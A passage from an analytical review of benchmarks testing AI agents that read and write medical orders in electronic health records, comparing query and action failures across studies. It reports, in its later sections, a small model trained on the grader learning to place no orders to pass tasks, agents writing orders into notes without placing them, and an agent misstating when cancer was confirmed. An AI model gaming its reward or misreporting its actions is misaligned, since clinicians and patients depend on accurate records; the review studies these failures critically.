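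However, the researchers made the 30 versions by inserting random patients, most of whom probably didn't have a tumour in the left kidney or two overlapping orders for heparin (a blood thinner). So the right action in many of these tasks may have been to do nothing, as it was in nearly all of the original medication tasks. An agent can do well on such tasks without placing many orders.

Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of failure on the new tasks:

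- **Duplicate heparin orders.** The agent had to find two orders for heparin and discontinue the older one, but it didn't know how. The grader expected it to create another order for the same drug with the status "canceled" or "completed".
- **Ondansetron in free text.** The agent had to discontinue drugs that prolong the QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. It cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed another because that entry had no drug code and named the drug only in free text.
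- **Missing heart rates.** The task asked for two averages, over 6 and 12 hours. When a patient had no readings, the agent answered with a single −1, and the grader wanted two.

The expected answer in the heparin case is to create a new order marked "canceled". In FHIR, a program would normally discontinue an order by amending it, but this agent could only search for drug orders and create new ones. On a real server, the new order would leave the old one active, and the patient would still have two active heparin orders. The failure looks like a gap in the agent's knowledge of medical records, and Chen and colleagues treat it as one. But an agent that learned to pass this task would have learned a workaround for a missing tool.

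The ondansetron case counts as a failed action, but the agent went wrong while reading. It could cancel an order but missed that there was a second one to cancel. A better tool for writing wouldn't have helped, but a search that also covered free text might have. Some of the failures on the original tasks may have a similar cause. Each search returned at most 200 items, to save money, while the grader checked up to 5,000, so the agent couldn't always see everything the grader checked.

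### Training a model on the writes themselves

Prompts and notes leave the model unchanged. In *Cura 1T*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), a different team at Actava AI, instead trained a model on healthcare tasks, including record-keeping like that in MedAgentBench. They started from Kimi-K2.6, an open trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and gave it three simple tools, one each for reading, writing and finishing.

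Kimi-K2.6 scored 84.7% before any of this training. The researchers say its main failure was brittle writes. The model often knew what to order but left out a required field, used a wrong code or filled in details that didn't match the request. In each training round, an AI agent sorted the model's failures by cause and generated new practice examples to target them. A person then decided whether to keep the result.

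| Stage | What changed | Success | Failures out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | Nothing | 84.7% | 46 |
| Round 1 | Practice at writes for new, synthetic patients | 94.3% | 17 |
| Round 2 | Added examples of related tool use that already worked | 96.7% | 10 |
| Round 3 | Corrected a bug in the test setup | 97.3% | 8 |
| Cura 1T, as released | Combined with training for other medical skills | 94.0% | 18 |

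The headline rise from 84.7% to 97.3% therefore slightly overstates the effect of training, because the last step only restored the intended prompt. If the researchers tested Kimi-K2.6 with the same bug, its 84.7% may also be a little low. They attribute the drop to 94.0% to making one model good at several medical skills at once. They also ran the development rounds at a lower temperature (0.6 instead of 1.0), so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

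In one of their examples, a single wrong field failed the task, which was to refer a patient to orthopedic surgery. Kimi-K2.6 chose the right code but marked the referral "routine", and the grader required "stat", meaning immediate. After the first round of training, the model wrote "stat" and passed. A field like this can fail all 30 tasks in the referral family, and the model passed 29 more tasks after the first round. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting one repeated mistake, but the researchers don't give scores by family, so the similar numbers may be a coincidence.

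As in the original benchmark, the server never carried out the model's orders, so the grader "rejected" these writes. A real FHIR server would accept a routine referral. Training of this kind teaches a model to match the benchmark's specification closely, and a hospital would want the same skill applied to its own specification.

Chen, Qi and colleagues kept the benchmark's tasks out of the training data, but they built that data from the model's failures on those tasks and used the benchmark scores to decide which rounds to keep. So Cura 1T was trained for this benchmark, though it didn't memorise the answers. Its improvement shows that training can remove most of these errors once someone has identified them, but it is weaker evidence about errors in other kinds of order.

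Kimi-K2.6 usually made the right decision and then filled in the form badly. A different diagnosis best fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, which probably passed every plain write and failed most conditional orders. Models can have low action scores for nearly opposite reasons, so a fix for one may do little for another.

### Query and action rates before and after

Yang and colleagues, unusually, report separate query and action success rates before and after adding their method, SELSM. It gives a model a memory of short lessons without changing the model itself. While an agent practises on a simulated record, a second model, DeepSeek V3.2, judges every step and writes a general lesson with the patient's details removed. Later, the system finds practice tasks with similar instructions, picks the step in them that most resembles the agent's current situation, and adds the lesson from that step to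 the prompt.

They tested it on their three open models:

| Model | Query, before | Query, after | Action, before | Action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 52.7% | 69.3% | 44.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.7% | 66.7% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| GLM4-32B | 30.7% | 41.3% | 16.7% | 60.7% |
| Average | 44.7% | 59.1% | 37.8% | 62.7% |

On average, the memory turned a 7-point lead for queries into a 4-point lead for actions, but the effect differed between models. Qwen3-32B went from a negligible gap to doing almost 13 points better on queries, while GLM4-32B went from 14 points better on queries to 19 points better on actions. Two of the three models now have larger gaps than before, and the average shrank only because the gaps favor different tasks and partly cancel out.

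Some of the improvement came from finishing more tasks. Without the memory, Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 85% of tasks and got 57% of those right. With it, the model completed all of them and got 71% right. Completing every task at the same 57% accuracy would have raised its overall score from 49% to 57%. The rest of the gain, from 57% to 71%, came from better answers and orders.

Yang and colleagues also ran the same models with two other memory systems. ExpeL extracts general rules from past attempts, and A-Mem, by their description, stores the attempts closer to their raw form. The next table gives the query rate minus the action rate, in percentage points.

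| Model | No memory | SELSM | ExpeL | A-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.0 | −4.0 | −6.7 | −34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.3 | +12.7 | −2.7 | +22.7 |
| GLM4-32B | +14.0 | −19.3 | +1.3 | +20.7 |

The same model can look much better at reading or much better at writing, depending on the memory attached to it. Removing just one step, which first matches instructions, barely changed Qwen3-30B-A3B's action rate, from 73.3% to 72.0%, but cut its query rate from 69.3% to 41.3%. This is probably because the agent began to receive lessons from unrelated tasks that had merely reached a similar-looking point. The query–action gap is therefore a property of the whole system of model, tools, prompt and memory, rather than of the model alone.

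These models are also much weaker than the best ones, and all three remained well short of a usable standard even with SELSM. GLM4-32B still ended about a quarter of its tasks with an invalid request.

### How large a gap can remain?

Developers and researchers usually publish only an overall score for the strongest models. Anthropic, for instance, lists MedAgentBench among its tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a single measure of task completion. An overall score still limits how large the gap can be, because the benchmark has 150 query tasks and 150 action tasks. If an agent fails F tasks, its action success rate trails its query success rate by the most when all the failures are actions. Its query success rate is then 100% and its action success rate is (150 − F)/150, so the gap is at most F/150, or twice the overall failure rate.

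Chen, Qi and colleagues ran three leading general models for comparison with Cura 1T. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7%, so it failed 19 tasks. Even if all 19 were action tasks, it still got 131 of the 150 action tasks right, or about 87%.

| Agent | Overall | Failures | Lowest possible action rate | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, redesigned scaffold | 91.0% | 27 | 82.0% | 18.0 points |
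| GPT-4.1, with memory | 98.0% | 6 | 96.0% | 4.0 points |
| Cura 1T, as released | 94.0% | 18 | 88.0% | 12.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | 19 | 87.3% | 12.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 26 | 82.7% | 17.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | about 32 | about 79% | about 21 points |

These are worst cases. If all the failures were queries instead, actions would be ahead by the same margin. A more realistic guess is that Opus 4.8's failures divide as Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2's did, with about three failed actions for every failed query. Opus 4.8 would then have failed about 14 actions and 5 queries, for success rates of 91% on actions and 97% on queries. The gap would be 6 points, compared with 31 for the older model.

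Opus 4.8 failed 19 tasks in total and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 26. These totals also rule out the old mistake of ordering the morning potassium test for every patient, which would have caused at least 27 failures. As far as Chen, Qi and colleagues report, these models had no special training or memory for the benchmark. Newer models seem to have solved much of the problem by following instructions better.

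High action scores are still very weak evidence of how well an agent prescribes. An agent could fail all three of the real drug orders that Ghafouri counted and still score 99% overall. The GPT-4.1 agent with memory scored 98.0%, which means it failed enough tasks that it could have missed all three.

All three general models in the table now have successors. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tested some of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on a different and harder set of 75 healthcare tasks. It found that models got steadily better from one generation to the next but still had plenty of room to improve. The models in the table can also score much lower on harder tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 89.4% of tasks here but completed fewer than half of the longer ones set by Liu and colleagues.

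## Does the gap return in longer clinical work?

The best models now pass about nine in ten of MedAgentBench's short tasks, but in spring 2026 none could finish half of a set of longer tasks based on real consultations. Some of that drop comes from length alone. It is unclear whether agents still read better than they write, because none of the studies of longer work gives separate success rates for queries and actions. They measure how far an agent gets in finding a fact, deciding what to do about it, and acting, and the decision seems to be the weakest step. Agents also sometimes write an order into their notes but never place it, a mistake that short tasks rarely reveal.

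### A whole consultation instead of one order

PhysicianBench, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, is based on electronic consultations at Stanford. A primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question, and the specialist reads the patient's record and writes back with advice. The researchers turned 100 of these cases, from 21 specialties, into instructions for an agent. A typical task involves gathering results from several visits, interpreting them, placing orders and writing a note. This takes about 27 tool calls, compared with three for the potassium order.

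Unlike in MedAgentBench, an agent in PhysicianBench actually writes its orders to the record system. Each task runs on its own FHIR server, and afterwards a program searches that server for the orders the agent created. The agent also sees an error message when a request fails, so it can try again. As in MedAgentBench, it can only create orders, not amend or cancel them.

The 100 tasks contain 670 checkpoints, or 6.7 each on average, and an agent completes a task only if it gets everything right. Three of the models also have scores on the short tasks, from the tests that Chen, Qi and colleagues ran for Cura 1T:

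| Model | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench | Pass rate per checkpoint that would give the PhysicianBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% | 66% |

The last column assumes that an agent passes each checkpoint independently with probability p, so it completes about p^6.7 of the tasks. GPT-5.5's 46.3% then corresponds to a p of 0.89, almost exactly its score on the short tasks, so length alone could explain its whole drop. But errors within a task are correlated, so the true pass rate per checkpoint is probably below 89%.

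Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on MedAgentBench's short tasks but completed 6% of the long tasks, a result that task length can't explain. The two sets of tests used different scaffolds, which may have suited some models better than others. Still, a hospital that chose between these two models by their MedAgentBench scores would have picked the wrong one for longer work.

### What failed checkpoints can and can't show

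Liu and colleagues sort the checkpoints into four types and report how each model's failures divide among them:

| Type | What the checkpoint tests | Share of failures, average of 12 models | Share of failures, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | Finding and reporting the facts that matter | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | Interpreting them, for example with a risk score or a choice of treatment | 50.4% | 42.5% |
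| Action execution | Creating the right orders on the server | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| Documentation | Writing a complete and safe note | 18.4% | 28.1% |

Actions account for 18.8% of all failures and retrieval for 12.4%, but these shares don't show whether models fail at actions more often than at retrieval. That also depends on how many checkpoints of each type there were. Suppose a model fails 12 retrieval checkpoints and 19 action checkpoints. If there were 100 of each, it failed 12% of retrievals and 19% of actions. With 200 action checkpoints instead, its action failure rate would be only 9.5%, lower than its retrieval failure rate.

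The paper reports 670 checkpoints in total but doesn't break them down by type, so the failure rate for each type is unknown. On the average figures, actions failed at a higher rate than retrieval unless the benchmark has at least 1.5 times as many action checkpoints as retrieval checkpoints (18.8 ÷ 12.4). That ratio is quite possible, because a single consultation can call for a drug, two blood tests and a referral. For Claude Opus 4.7, the two shares are nearly equal, at 14.3% and 14.2%.

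Liu and colleagues also note that action errors make up a similar share of every model's failures, between 14% and 21%. They conclude that turning decisions into entries is a problem "largely independent of model capability". The shares don't support this, because a model with fewer total failures and the same action share makes fewer action errors. GPT-5.5, for example, had fewer failures than Claude Opus 4.6 in every category, including actions.

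The paper breaks down results by kind of task, which is its closest equivalent to separate query and action scores. Averaged over the 12 models, agents completed 24% of tasks about diagnosis and interpretation, 23% of diagnostic workups, 19% of prescribing tasks and 16% of treatment plans. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44% of the diagnosis tasks and 28% of the prescribing tasks, while GPT-5.5 had a gap of only five points. This is weak evidence of a gap between queries and actions, because there are only 13 diagnosis tasks and they also involve actions.

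### The order that is written down but never placed

In most of PhysicianBench's action failures, at least for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the agent names the correct order in its note but never creates it on the server. Liu and colleagues call this an "output gap". It could be dangerous because a doctor who reads the note may assume the order exists, much as the VA's clinicians assumed their lost orders had gone through.

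In their example, Claude Opus 4.6 has to review the treatment of a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol, and then write a plan. She has written in to report fatigue, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat. The agent's plan mentions a referral to cardiology, but the agent never created the referral.

Liu and colleagues describe this as an urgent referral that the agent named but failed to order. But in the plan they reproduce, the agent wrote "Refer to Cardiology if BP remains poorly controlled after 4-6 weeks." Under that plan, the referral was not yet due. If the patient needed to see a cardiologist urgently, the agent's mistake was deciding to wait. The researchers classify a failed checkpoint by what it tests, so they can count an error of judgement as an action failure.

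The instruction may also have contributed. The version printed in the paper asks for a management plan with lab tests and referrals, saved to a file. The system prompt mentions tools for placing orders, but a person could still read the instruction as a request for recommendations. The specialists in the original consultations only gave advice and left the orders to the primary care doctor. Some output gaps may therefore arise because it is unclear whether the agent is supposed to place the orders.

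It is sometimes better for an agent not to carry out everything it writes. In this case, the agent had also misdiagnosed the patient. Her adrenal glands still made aldosterone, a hormone that helps control blood pressure, but the agent decided that they didn't and recommended a substitute, fludrocortisone. If it had ordered everything in its plan, it would have prescribed this drug, which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium in a patient who doesn't need it.

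### Choosing the next step

The WARD benchmark separates the choice of an action from its execution. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the hospital histories of 40 patients, most of them with cancer, and marked 240 points at which doctors had to make a decision. At each point, the model receives the full record up to then. Its tasks include picking out the relevant evidence, describing the patient's current state and listing the next actions.

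The researchers score these lists with F1, which rewards correct items and penalises both missing and surplus ones:

F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + surplus + missing)

Suppose the reference answer has three actions and the model proposes nine, including all three. The other six are surplus, so its F1 is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. If only one of the nine is correct, its F1 is 2 ÷ 12, or 17%.

Among the 12 models that produced usable answers, the median F1 was 48.42% for recognising evidence, 17.72% for the patient's state and 11.81% for next actions. Ding and colleagues see this as a widening gap between recognising evidence and acting on it, but part of the difference comes from how they score the answers. A model recognises evidence by picking entries from a given list, but it has to describe actions in its own words, and a second model judges whether they mean the same as the reference. A partial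 match gets no credit. If the reference action is to continue chemotherapy after checking blood counts, kidney function, liver function and symptoms, an answer that mentions only the blood counts is scored as one surplus action and one missing action.

Three physicians answered the same questions at 50 of the decision points, which gives a fairer standard:

| F1 on the same 50 decision points | Nine models, mean | Three physicians, mean | Physicians ÷ models |
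|---|---|---|---|
| Linking evidence to conclusions and actions | 11.85% | 21.55% | 1.8 |
| Patient's current state | 14.70% | 28.15% | 1.9 |
| Next actions | 15.79% | 35.01% | 2.2 |

Even the physicians' agreement with the reference on actions was only about a third, with individual scores ranging from 27% to 43%. A model's score of 12% is therefore still poor, but much less so than it looks. The models trail the physicians most on actions, but the gap is not much wider than on the other measures. Ding and colleagues give no physicians' score for recognising evidence, so it's unclear how much of the fall from 48% on evidence to 12% on actions would also appear in doctors.

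None of this tests writing to a record. The model has no tools here and submits its actions as text. It can't lose points for a wrong drug code or a rejected request, and a perfect list wouldn't show that it could place the orders. (Format still mattered. Three medical models, including Google's Med-PaLM 2, never produced an answer in the required structure.)

WARD's interactive part comes closer to real work. Four models managed ten of the cases from start to finish through a simulated record, usually with up to 40 actions per case. Only 11.46% of their 1,204 actions advanced the case. Another 52.66% were valid but produced nothing new, and 27.66% came before a step they depended on. These actions include questions to the patient and searches of the record, so the 11.46% isn't an action success rate in the earlier sense either.

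The simulation can return only results that exist in the real patient's record, so it returns nothing when a model takes a sensible step that the patient's doctors didn't take. In one case, GPT-5.6 SOL, an OpenAI model from July 2026, found that a biopsy showed invasive breast cancer and ordered tests for hormone receptors and HER2. Doctors routinely use these tests to choose a treatment, but the record had no results for them, so the order earned no credit. Physicians who reviewed five failed runs judged 24 of 168 unrewarded actions to be clinically reasonable.

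Those 24 don't help the models much. After the biopsy result, GPT-5.6 SOL took 31 more actions without making progress. It repeated the same order word for word and later asked for the report of an operation that hadn't taken place. Only one of the 40 runs reached the end of its case, whereas a scripted solution finished all ten cases within the same limits. Raising the limit to 60 actions didn't let any more runs finish. Some runs failed for technical reasons, including nine of the ten by Gemini 3.6 Flash, which kept producing invalid tool calls.

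### Orders that a doctor has already worked out

Agents do much better when a doctor tells them what to write. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, built 324 short sessions from the records of a Boston hospital. In each one, a simulated doctor makes four requests in a row, and the agent can search the record, write to it or question a simulated patient. Another model marks each answer against a checklist. These are the average scores of 14 models in English:

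| Kind of request | Average checklist score |
|---|---|
| Look up one fact | 82.6% |
| Write or update an entry | 76.1% |
| Give a clinical recommendation | 54.9% |
| Gather information from several sources | 47.5% |

Whether models are worse at writing than reading depends on the kind of reading. They score 6.5 points lower on writing than on simple lookups, but almost 29 points higher on writing than on gathering information. The information-gathering category includes both record searches and patient interviews, and all 14 models interviewed patients poorly, so its score understates how well they gather facts from the record alone.

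In the write requests that the paper prints, the doctor has already made the decision. One asks the agent to reduce "it", meaning the diabetes drug metformin, to 250 mg by mouth once a day. The agent has to remember which drug "it" refers to and fill in the order, but it doesn't have to choose the drug or the dose. This task is closer to recording a dictated blood pressure than to the conditional orders in MedAgentBench, and the high scores fit the earlier evidence that plain writes are the easier kind.

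Agents still did worse on writes when the doctor left out the verb. Their average score was 55.6%, compared with about 90% when the request kept the verb but referred back to something said earlier. Without a verb, the agent can't easily tell whether the doctor wants a new order or is asking about an existing one. But the two scores come from different requests, so the missing verb may not explain the whole difference. When Du and colleagues restored the full wording of all the verbless requests, most of which weren't writes, eight models improved by only 2.2 points on average.

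The 76.1% is also less reliable than PhysicianBench's results. Only 135 of the 1,296 requests are writes, always at the end of a session. The researchers score tool use indirectly, by giving the judge the agent's answer, the facts from the record and the checklist. If the judge doesn't see the tool calls, an agent could get credit for announcing an order it never placed, a failure that Liu and colleagues found to be common.

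The results also cast some doubt on Gemini 3.1 Pro's 6% in PhysicianBench. Gemini came within two points of GPT-5.4 here, whereas GPT-5.4 completed 28% of the PhysicianBench tasks. Gemini may have worked badly with the PhysicianBench scaffold.

### Acting before reading enough

An agent can also choose badly because it acts before it has the facts. The best experiment on this comes from outside medicine. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied agents in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and shopping. They took 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and had another model identify the main cause of each failure. In 11 runs (36.7%), the agent made a change without information that it needed and could have looked up. In another 10 (33.3%), it had already seen the information it needed but overlooked it.

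One agent, for example, had to delete a payment card from every app. It deleted the card in one and assumed no other app had it on file. An agent in a hospital could make the same mistake if it stopped one heparin order and never searched for a second.

The researchers then tried several ways to make the agent read more. The scores are the percentage of tasks completed:

| What they added | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
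|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| A prompt to survey the apps at the start | 61.9% | Not reported |
| A prompt to inspect things before acting on them, not guess | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Both prompts | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Both prompts and a separate check before each change | 78.0% | 62.6% |

Prompting the agent to inspect before acting accounts for more than half of the total gain on the harder tasks. A survey at the start didn't help by itself, probably because the agent didn't yet know which details it would need, and its findings were many steps back by the time it acted. In the full method, a second agent pauses the first before every change. It brings up relevant facts from earlier in the run, looks up anything missing and can block the change if the facts contradict it.

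When Jiang and colleagues asked the agent to criticise and revise its proposed actions without reading anything more, its score on the harder tasks fell from 42.0% to 40.1%. The revisions often relied on new false assumptions. The full method also helped stronger models, but less. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the harder tasks from 73.4% to 84.2%.

Medical agents show both of the failures that Jiang and colleagues describe. In WARD, GPT-5.6 Terra, a sister model of SOL, had a patient undergo definitive cancer surgery before seeing the biopsy result. It read the report afterwards and then stated that cancer had been confirmed before the surgery. Of the 39 unfinished runs, 15 included an action taken too early. The agent in the adrenal case instead failed to act on what it had read. It opened a note that gave the correct form of the disease, called the note "very informative", and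 then wrote a plan for the other form.

### Reading, deciding or writing?

These studies offer three explanations for agents' struggles with longer work: they reason badly, fail to turn good decisions into entries, or read too little. Two of the studies come close to testing these explanations separately, because each takes one part of the job away from the model.

At WARD's decision points, the model already has all the available records, so it doesn't need to search for them. It still does less than half as well as physicians at choosing the next action. The write requests in Du and colleagues' sessions leave little to decide, and models score 76% on them. Together, these results suggest that models are weakest at deciding what to do. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used mostly different models and WARD's scoring is much stricter.

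The failures in PhysicianBench fit the same pattern, with about half of them in clinical reasoning, though "weak reasoning" is too broad a label for most of these. When Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 more closely, they found few outright wrong conclusions. Usually the agent's answer was broadly right but left something out, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning. Such omissions are still serious in a prescription, but a good checklist might prevent many of them, whereas it wouldn't help an agent that didn't understand the disease.

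Too little reading probably contributes to these omissions. GPT-5.5 made 42 tool calls per task and Claude Opus 4.6 made 25, and the difference was large on the tasks that only GPT-5.5 got right. GPT-5.5 also reported the record more accurately. Opus 4.6 said one patient was not taking a drug for stomach acid, although the record listed pantoprazole, which is one. However, the number of calls does not reliably predict success across models. Kimi-K2.6 made as many calls as GPT-5.5 and completed 17% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 made only 16 per task and completed 29%.

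ACCORD provides the strongest evidence that reading matters, because it changed how the agent read and measured the effect. The other studies only classify failures after the fact, and the classes overlap. For example, the error of the agent that read the note about the adrenal disease and then contradicted it would count as a reasoning failure in PhysicianBench and as overlooked information in ACCORD. None of these studies tried ACCORD's prompts on medical records, so we don't know whether they would help as much there.

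Models do translate decisions into entries poorly, but this explanation has the least support as the main cause. Apart from the output gap, the best evidence for it comes from the ten interactive cases, where GPT-5.6 Terra chose better next actions than GPT-5.6 SOL (an F1 of 26% against 22%), but SOL completed more of the required steps (38% against 28%). With only ten cases, that reversal could easily be chance, and it involves planning and timing as much as filling in orders.

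### Results from newer models

The newest models in Liu and colleagues' results are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. WARD includes somewhat newer models, and its results show the gap between recognising evidence and choosing actions narrowing among OpenAI's models, from 49 points for GPT-5.1 (November 2025) to 35 for GPT-5.6 SOL. Part of the narrowing comes from SOL's lower score for evidence (56% against 63%), and the rest from its higher score for next actions (21% against 14%). GPT-5.6 Terra scored 25% for next actions, not far below the weakest of the three physicians, although the physicians answered at only some of the same decision points.

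Administrative work looks no easier than clinical work. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long healthcare workflows with many rules, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment. The best of 30 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of tasks. When agents did all the tasks in a single session, the success rate dropped to 3.8%. This drop is much steeper than any effect of length in PhysicianBench, where every task starts afresh.

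Claude Opus 5.5, a successor to the Claude models in PhysicianBench, had the highest success rate in *HealthAgentBench*, at 57.3%. This isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 46.3% in PhysicianBench, because *HealthAgentBench* has different tasks, including some with medical images. When the researchers made the work longer by combining more tasks into one, Opus 5.5 did no worse as long as it could hand parts of the work to other agents. The effect on other models varied. Some of the tasks that remained hard don't involve orders, such as interpreting CT and MRI scans exactly and finding every error in a set of records.

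## Does an agent write the same order twice, and does it know whether the order went through?

Most of the scores so far come from a single attempt at each task, so they don't show whether an agent would place the same order again. In MedAgentBench, no order reached the medical record, so its scores also don't show whether an order that the agent reports as placed is really there. Small open models often write something different each time. The strongest models cope well when a reply from the server gets lost, but in some situations no agent can tell whether its order went through, however carefully it checks.

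### The same task, five times

The Qwen3-4B runs mentioned earlier belong to a larger experiment on consistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues took 50 of MedAgentBench's action tasks, ten from each family, and ran each one five times with identical inputs. They also tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, another small model that a hospital could run on its own computers. Both models ran at a temperature of 0.05, which leaves almost no randomness in their choice of words, and at 0.7, which allows a fair amount, for a total of 1,000 runs.

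They then compared what the agent had sent, including the address it went to. An "order" here means any attempted write, including recording a blood pressure. The comparison excludes tasks in which a model never wrote anything, because they contain no orders to compare.

| Number of tasks, out of 50 | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ordered something at least once | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
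| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order present on some runs only | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Order went to different addresses | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Different code, value or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Orders differed, but the verdict stayed the same | 3 | 10 | 3 | 22 |

At the higher temperature, Llama never produced the same orders on all five runs of a task. Two of its runs of the same task, chosen at random, had different orders 78% of the time, compared with 29% for Qwen3-4B.

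Among the 28 tasks with different content, the codes differed in 23, the recorded values in 18, and the dose in only three. In one task, Llama recorded the same blood pressure of 118/77 in three ways. It put "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure (the higher number) in one run, 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower number) in another, and 77 under the diastolic code in a third, which is correct for that half of the reading. A doctor who saw only the diastolic entry of 118 would think the patient had dangerously high blood pressure.

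When an order appeared on only some runs, sometimes the mistake was writing it, not leaving it out. At the higher temperature, Llama wrote something at least once in 15 of the 20 magnesium and potassium tasks. By Ghafouri's count, only three of the 20 call for a drug, so Llama wrote something unnecessary in at least 12 of the 15.

The grader's verdict often doesn't show these differences. In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks, all five runs failed, although the agent's actions differed from run to run. One failed run may leave out a referral while another sends it to an address that doesn't work, and a hospital would have to fix those problems differently.

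Consistent entries can also be wrong. At the lower temperature, Llama made identical blood pressure entries on all five runs of each task, and all of them were wrong. At the higher temperature, its entries varied between runs in all ten tasks, and 28% of the runs passed.

Setting the temperature to 0, as MedAgentBench does, doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same reply every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this with short clinical prompts. When the computer handled one request at a time, 20 identical requests produced 20 identical replies, but when it handled other requests alongside, four of the 12 test set-ups produced more than one reply. Processing requests together changes the order of some arithmetic, and the tiny rounding differences can change which word the model picks. Only the wording changed in these tests, but a busy hospital server would also process requests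 together.

Both models were small and heavily compressed, with each weight stored in four bits. When the researchers reran Qwen3-4B at the higher temperature with less compression, using eight bits per weight, the ten tasks with inconsistent orders remained inconsistent. The misdirected orders disappeared, but all ten tasks now had runs with no order, up from four tasks at four bits.

These rates are weak evidence of how a leading model with well-designed tools would behave. The agents used the original scaffold, with its hand-written web requests, and most of their runs failed. No task passed on every run while the agent's order changed between runs. The two closest cases differed only in the label attached to the same code, such as "Orthopaedic surgical referral" against "Orthopedic surgery referral". The study therefore shows that agents fail inconsistently, but it is still unknown whether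 a capable agent's successful orders also vary from run to run.

Stronger models vary in whether they succeed, as GPT-5.5's repeated attempts at PhysicianBench showed. *World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. After training on worked examples, the model solved 44.9% of test tasks at least once in four tries, but only 25.5% in all four. Neither result shows whether the successful attempts contained the same orders.

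### A success message for every order

When an agent in MedAgentBench sends a POST request, the benchmark's program only checks that the content is valid JSON, the data format that orders use, and then returns a success message. The designers chose not to pass orders on to the record server because it takes about 90 seconds to start, and restarting it for each of the 300 tasks would take seven and a half hours per model. In the 1,000 runs by Bellibatlu and colleagues, agents sent 189 orders for referrals and tests, and the server held none of them afterwards.

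The researchers checked whether this makes a difference by sending one of these orders to the real server. At the address for ServiceRequest resources, the server returned "201 Created" and stored the order. At its general address, it rejected the same order with code 400. Agents in the study used both addresses, sometimes for the same task, and got the same success message each time.

A high action success rate in MedAgentBench therefore means that the agent wrote requests the grader accepts, not that a server stored them. This also applies to the 91% and 98% that Chen and colleagues reported, because they redesigned the agent but didn't change this part of the benchmark.

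It's less clear that this makes the scores too high. None of the 251 passing runs in the rerun study had sent an order to the address that rejects it, so the grader wasn't giving credit for that mistake. The false confirmations may even lower some scores, because an agent could try again after a real rejection but has no reason to after reading "success". That could have happened to Qwen3-4B, which failed every referral task and often used the wrong address.

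Another problem does inflate the success rate. In their study of training, Mantravadi and colleagues tested a program that ends every task immediately without reading or writing anything. It passed 250 (41.7%) of the 600 tasks in the original benchmark and the newer set by Chen and colleagues combined. The program can pass only the 90 conditional tasks in the original set, so at least 160 of its passes came from the 300 newer tasks. The GPT-4.1 agent's 88.67% on the newer tasks is thus less impressive than it looked, since doing nothing would have scored at least 53%.

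Training can make this worse. Mantravadi and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding it for passing these tasks. Within 200 steps it learned to place no orders, and it passed none of the tasks that needed one. They then built a corrected set of 508 tasks, of which the idle program passes only 8.9%.

Some newer benchmarks do execute writes, including PhysicianBench and the sandbox described in *FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026). The sandbox runs 43 tasks about appointments and genetic testing on a FHIR server that the researchers can reset. After each task, a program checks both the agent's answer and the server's contents, so an order that the server rejected can't pass as completed.

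Because the server sends real error messages, an agent can also learn from them. Mokssit and colleagues gave agents a memory of lessons from earlier attempts, and the best version improved success on new tasks by 9.1%. They ran each task three times but compared only whether the agent succeeded. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no clinical benchmark before theirs that compared the orders themselves across identical runs.

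### When the reply gets lost

Even a benchmark that executes every write can overstate agents' performance if its server always replies. On a real network, an agent may send an order and have the request time out without a reply, leaving it unclear whether the server stored the order before the connection failed.

Take the order for 30 mEq of potassium. If the server stored it and the agent sends it again, the patient has two active orders, for 60 mEq in total. If the server never received it and the agent gives up, the patient gets no potassium. The agent sees the same timeout message in both cases, so neither habit is safe:

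| What the agent does after the timeout | If the server had stored the order | If it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the order again | Two orders | One order |
| Gives up | One order | No order |
| Reads the record and resends only if the order is missing | One order | One order |

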